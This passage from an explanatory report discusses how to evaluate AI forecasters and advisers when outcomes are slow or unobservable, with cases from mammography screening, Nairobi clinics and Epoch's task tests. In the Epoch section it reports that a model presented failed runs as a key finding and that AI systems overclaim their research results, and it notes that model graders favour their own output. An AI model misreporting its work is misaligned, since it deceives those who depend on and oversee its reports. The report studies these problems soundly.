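Together, the rules tracked accuracy fairly well, but the one that applies most directly to aid was among the weakest. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also tracked their Brier scores, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, so checking consistency added only a modest amount of information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

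Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. The forecasts then broke those rules less often, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues found something similar with newer models. When a language model with no extra training for the task revised the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A mathematical correction that moved the forecasts to consistent values improved the score by 3%. The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts as well as the numbers. It cut inconsistency by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%, compared with under 3% without the reasoning. In the famine case, the reasoning might show that the model had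 used an outdated aid plan for one answer and a newer one for another.

A coherent forecaster can still be wrong about everything. A model that answers 50% to every question obeys many of the consistency rules. Or suppose the true risk is 60% without aid and 10% with it, but a model gives 30% and 5%. With a 70% chance of aid, it puts the overall risk at 12.5%, which is consistent with its other answers. The model understates both the risk and the benefit of aid by half, and a donor who relies on it may decide that aid isn't worth the cost. An agency can therefore use consistency checks to reject a forecaster, but it needs other evidence before trusting one that passes.

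### Predicting what other forecasters will say

If nobody can ever observe the outcome, evaluators can score forecasters against each other's forecasts. Karger and colleagues do this with a method they call reciprocal scoring. They recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. They give larger prizes for closer predictions.

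The method relies on what each forecaster expects of the others. A forecaster who believes the other group will research the question carefully can usually best predict its answer by getting as close to the truth as careful research allows. But if everyone expects everyone else to give the first number that comes up in a web search, they can all win by giving that number too. Karger and colleagues argue that this shortcut stops working if people know that at least one participant always does the research, and if the prize is large enough to make matching that participant worthwhile.

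An experiment in June 2021 tested the effect of rewarding forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters, using questions that did resolve. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for coming close to the panel's forecasts, and the third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy directly worked slightly better.

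This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that they would be right on a question nobody can check, because the test used short-term questions with plenty of public data. An accurate panel is a good target for short-term questions like these, but organisers can't know whether the panel is accurate about a famine that aid may prevent.

Karger and colleagues then applied the method to questions with no observable answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their top single policy was the stay-at-home order. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such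 orders, but those studies mostly covered looser versions.

The teams also forecast total deaths without any sudden change of policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported about 379,000. They had given a toll that high roughly a one in four chance, so that miss alone is not a serious failure. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and nearly three times as many people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement on policies gave no sign of this error, since teams that read the same studies and share the same assumptions can agree closely and both be wrong.

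Reciprocal scoring can penalize a forecaster for reporting what she has learned if others don't know it. Suppose every forecaster puts the risk of famine without aid at 30% because they all trust the same rainfall outlook. One of them learns that fighters have closed the roads and raises her own estimate to 60%. If she doubts that the other group will hear about it, she can expect a better score by still reporting 30%. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups to address this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%.

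That remedy may not work for language models. Fifty copies of one model using the same search engine do not have 50 independent chances to find a report about closed roads. Models from different companies may also share much of their training data. An agency that used reciprocal scoring with AI forecasters would at least need to give them different sources and include some people with local knowledge.

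Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for extreme risks, where feedback is slow or absent. Forecasts of AI progress suggest how skilled forecasters can all be wrong on such subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them all for agreeing on 5%, even though AI solved one of the problems within months.

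## AI advice judged by experts, early measures and late outcomes

A forecast gives the chance of a famine, while advice recommends an action, such as sending cash to one district before another. Advice is harder to score because, even if an agency follows it and the district avoids famine, nobody knows what would have happened under the rejected option. Consistency checks can find contradictions in a model's advice, but they can't show whether following it helps.

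A trial can get around this by giving the advice to randomly chosen decision-makers and comparing what happens to the people they serve with what happens to those served by the others. The outcome that matters may still take years to appear, or be too rare to compare. Evaluators can wait for it, ask experts to rate the decisions, or use a substitute outcome, which is an early measurement used in place of the late one. In medicine, researchers have sometimes used more than one of these methods on the same AI tool, so we can check whether the results agreed.

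### Waiting for the cancers that screening missed

Sweden invites most women to breast screening every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each scan. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to reading with AI support. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

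When a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the error shows up later as an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues define this as a cancer that screening did not detect and that was diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Their trial of AI-supported mammography screening therefore produced figures on detection and workload years before it could show what the radiologists had missed. They published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

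| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (first 80,033 women) | 6.1 | 5.1 | First analysis, 2023 |
| Healthy women called back (false positives) | 1.5% | 1.5% | First analysis, 2023 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Second early analysis |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | January 2026 |
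| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | January 2026 |

The first analysis also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the difference in detection at that stage just missed statistical significance, and the analysis was reported as evidence that detection had not fallen.

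As the early figures had indicated, false positives stayed equal in the two groups and AI did not make screening worse. The final interval cancer rate was "non-inferior", meaning that the trial could rule out an increase larger than a margin set in advance. Hospitals that want to save radiologists' time needed that result, because a radiologist reading alone might have missed dangerous tumours while finding more harmless ones.

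The early figures were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers would also have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.21 per 1,000, about 15% as much. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have harmed anyone.

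Doctors treat the cancers they find, so nobody can observe how an individual tumour would have developed untreated, just as nobody can observe how an aided district would have fared without aid. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra detection was a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval cancer rates don't settle whether the panel is right. If AI mainly found dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them in the AI group.

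Even the fall of 0.21 may be due to chance. The news service ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, but the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With counts that small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives a 16% fall in invasive interval cancers, based on even fewer cases.

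Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, a statistically significant gain, but about two-thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, including any that were harmless. Sensitivity is recall, with interval cancers as the misses, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had not reduced interval cancers at all, sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

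Waiting is also a bigger problem for AI than for most medical tools, because the software may be updated before the results arrive. The final results appeared three years after the last woman joined the trial, and they apply to version 1.7.0 of the software. A hospital that buys a newer version has to assume that it is at least as good. Deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent, take even longer to count.

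### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Expert ratings are much faster. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician makes every decision. Timing mattered, as it did for the sepsis alarms. Penda first tried running the check when patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

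*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits, with and without an AI advice tool, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its advice without displaying it. Then 108 doctors who did not know which clinicians had access rated the records of 5,666 visits.

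Experts found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The error ratings and the patients' reports differ widely in their overall levels, as well as in how much the tool changed them. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the doctors who rated the visits must have found treatment errors in about 57% of those without the tool. Yet about 96% of patients who answered felt better within eight days. Most primary care patients have illnesses that clear up on their own, so most of these errors can't have affected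 recovery in the first week. Some could still do harm later, for example by making bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

The doctors also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error. They found such errors in roughly half of visits, so two doctors would agree by chance about 50% of the time. A score of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time. Random disagreement wouldn't make the tool look better than it was, because the doctors didn't know who had used it.

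A bigger concern is that the experts saw only what clinicians had written. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. If two clinicians gave a patient the same advice, the one who wrote it down would seem to have made fewer errors. Nobody can tell from the records how much of the improvement came from fuller notes.

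Patients' own reports have problems too. Patients whose clinician gave them an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An evaluator who used return visits or satisfaction as the outcome might therefore reward bad prescribing.

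The study measured the combined effect of the software and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool often ignored its warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, praised those who used the tool well and showed each one how they ranked. The 13% figure comes from the weeks after that. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an outside test.

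### The trial that followed patients

Another team, which included three of the Penda researchers, ran a trial with patients' health as the main outcome (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

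Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, so if its patients were sicker than most, the raw rates would make the tool look less effective than it was.

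The 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe, that it did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. But the interval includes reductions large enough to matter to a clinic, so the trial did not detect a reduction but does not rule one out.

A trial of this size had little chance of detecting the benefit the ratings suggested. Suppose a 13% fall in treatment errors led to a 13% drop in treatment failures, from 2% of patients to 1.74%. Researchers would need about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, roughly nine times as many as they had. They would need still more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

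Expert ratings again favoured the tool. Among 2,000 visits, the odds that experts agreed with the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the specific practices the team checked, such as correct antibiotic use or finding malnutrition in children, did not clearly improve, and clinicians with AI were slightly less likely to identify patients at risk of diabetes. Some of these checks covered fewer patients (only 315 for antibiotics), so they don't refute the ratings, but they are consistent with the suspicion that raters were partly responding to better notes.

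The control group may also have improved. The trial began four days after the period covered by Korom and colleagues' study, in nearly all the same clinics. In that study, clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes before the tool warned them, and one noticed a "ripple effect" on colleagues who didn't have the tool. If any of the trial's control clinicians had used the tool before the trial or learned from people who had, the measured benefit would be smaller than the true benefit.

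The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, led with the ratings, although the same trial showed no clear benefit to patients' health.

Individual successes are even harder to interpret. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's condition she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the condition and started treatment. The catch may well have been important for that child, and a trial with a 2% failure rate could easily fail to detect a few such cases. But Njeri can't know whether someone would have found the condition at the next visit, and nobody collects stories about warnings that wasted a visit.

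### Good advice that people did not follow

In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, followed part of it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28% of cases.

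Evaluators who scored only the alerts would have rated the tool highly, while those who measured only patient outcomes would have found no clear effect. Neither method would have shown how often clinicians disregarded advice that experts thought sound. An evaluator of an aid model could likewise record what the model recommended, what the agency did and when the aid arrived, instead of only comparing the recommendation with later hunger.

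Korom and colleagues ran the tool in shadow mode for some clinicians, recording its advice without showing it to them. This let them count how often a red warning still applied at the end of a visit, whether or not the clinician had seen it. After the coaching began, a warning still applied at the end of about 20% of visits where clinicians could see the advice and 40% where they could not. An agency could similarly run a model on every district and show its advice to only some offices. Comparing the offices would show whether the advice changed decisions, but not whether it improved them.

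### Grading work by hand

Some advice doesn't concern a particular patient or district, so expert opinion is the only way to judge it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, such as planning an experiment or writing a short research report, with about as much background as a new employee. People then graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues.

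The two best models met 65% of those standards. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing the task, because a manager would have sent the work back. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

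A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models were still below the employee standard on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hand grading therefore picked up a difference between the models that the benchmarks had missed, though the gap may instead reflect differences between these tasks and the benchmarks' tasks.

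With so few tasks, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap. The graders also measured how closely a model's work matched what Epoch's staff consider good, and nobody checked whether the staff were right. That test is reasonable for chart design, where the staff are the customers, but weaker for advice on aid, where all the experts may share a mistaken view of what prevents famine.

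An average score can also hide a failure that makes a plan unusable. An aid plan could meet nine of ten standards, including those for prices, quantities and transport, and score 90% even though it sends the food to the wrong district. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding in advance which failures make a plan unusable and reporting how many plans had none of them.

### When the grader is also a model

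Expert grading is slow and expensive, as RAND, a US research organisation, notes in a report on using models as graders instead. But models may not judge their own work fairly. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to human work that people had graded higher. This was evidence of bias, but without the human grades it might have looked as though the models had done better work.

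Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. Owen and Bye (2026) describe a related failure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, for which they asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the paper's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

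The size of the bias varies. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models score short stories and found that they favoured their own model family only slightly. Using a grader from a different company may therefore help less than it seems, at least where the bias comes from something all the models share, such as a tendency to score long, orderly text highly.

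The Penda study shows how this could affect a real evaluation. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. Each model agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other, which suggests that the models were good graders. But the tool cut treatment errors by 19% and 22% according to the models' ratings, and by 13% according to the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because the clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to check. Notes that pass one OpenAI model's checks may also get good ratings from another.

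A model grader can agree closely with doctors and still give a biased result. In an invented example, doctors rate 100 visits with a tool and 100 without, and find 45 errors with the tool and 50 without, a reduction of 10%. The model gives the same verdicts except on five visits where the clinician used the tool. It misses an error in each of those because the notes are worded in a style it rates highly. The model agrees with the doctors on 195 of 200 visits, or 97.5%, but it finds 40 errors with the tool and 50 without, which doubles the apparent reduction to 20%.

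If a model grader misses more errors in one group than in the other, a human check can correct the comparison, provided evaluators do it separately for each group. Suppose a model grades 10,000 visits in each group and finds errors in 40% with the tool and 50% without. Doctors then regrade a random 500 from each group. Their error rate is five percentage points higher than the model's in the group with the tool and the same as the model's in the other group, so the corrected rates are 45% and 50%. If the evaluators pooled the two samples, they would add 2.5 points to both rates, and the gap would stay at 10 points instead of falling to 5.

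This corrects the model towards the doctors' opinion, so any errors in that opinion carry over to the corrected figures. If longer notes sway the doctors, the corrected figures will have the same bias.

### Combining early measures into a surrogate index

Evaluators can also use statistics instead of opinion to link early measures to the late outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a method for this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Evaluators need older data with both the early measures and the late outcome, and a trial with only the early measures so far.

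Suppose an agency wants to know whether AI advice to district offices reduces child deaths over six months, but has only the first month's data on two early measures, diet and malnutrition. Older records, invented for this example, show how many children in each diet and malnutrition group died in the following months.

| Child's condition after one month | Later deaths per 1,000 | Share of children, with AI advice | Share of children, without |
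| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate diet, not malnourished | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| Poor diet, not malnourished | 10 | 30% | 40% |
| Adequate diet, malnourished | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Poor diet, malnourished | 40 | 10% | 20% |

The evaluators assign each child in the trial the death rate for their condition, then average within each group. That gives 11.5 expected deaths per 1,000 with the advice and 15.5 without, so the estimated effect is four fewer deaths per 1,000. With more measures, a regression replaces the table, but the steps are the same. Using several measures helps because a programme may affect survival through diet, weight and illness, and any single measure would miss part of the effect.

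Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with about 35% less statistical error than an estimate from the long-term data.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Two children with the same diet and weight after a month must have the same chance of surviving whether or not their district office used AI. Diet and weight must also still relate to death as they did in the older records.

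Surrogacy fails if the advice has an effect that the early measures don't capture. Suppose the model recommends spending on food instead of vaccination. Diets improve as in the table, but measles spreads and kills six more children per 1,000 in every row. The true death rate with the advice is then 17.5 per 1,000, two more than without it, but the index still shows four fewer. Something like this may have happened among displaced people in Baidoa in 2022, when hunger eased but deaths rose.

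Data from the first month cannot reveal the error, because the extra deaths have not happened yet. Evaluators can calculate how large a hidden harm would reverse the result (here, more than four deaths per 1,000) and judge whether a harm that large is plausible. They can also test the index on earlier programmes whose late results are known. Agreement between the index and those results is reassuring only if the new programme works in a similar way, and AI advice may lead to choices that no earlier programme made.

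In the Nairobi clinics, careful clinicians may write fuller notes and also have healthier patients, so an index built from past records would link long notes to good health. A tool that prompted everyone to write more would then raise the index without making anyone healthier. The risk is greater if developers train a model to improve the index, because training may raise the early measures in ways unrelated to the late outcome.

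### The same adviser, different results

Even a reliable estimate of the average effect can mislead, because people use advice differently. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues reported a five-month trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4-based adviser to consult over WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide.

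On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, and owners whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be 3.5%, which a trial this small could not distinguish from zero.

Both groups asked for similar amounts of advice. Otis and colleagues concluded from the message logs that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. This explanation is tentative because the questions were not randomly assigned. Struggling owners may also have had less money to carry out a good suggestion, or less experience to recognise a bad one. Experts rating the adviser's messages one by one could have scored both groups' advice the same and missed the difference in results.

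Penda's clinicians showed a milder version of the same split. As coaching continued, most left fewer red warnings unresolved, but those who had ignored the most warnings got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues also describe Penda as an especially favourable place for digital tools, so a clinic with slower computers and no coaches might benefit less.

An aid agency could face this problem with district offices. An office with trucks, cash and experienced staff might turn a model's advice into faster deliveries, while one without them might drop a workable plan for a better one that it can't carry out. To find out, evaluators would have to classify offices before the trial and compare the effect of the advice in each class. With two classes of equal size, detecting a difference between them takes about four times as many offices as detecting an average effect of the same size.
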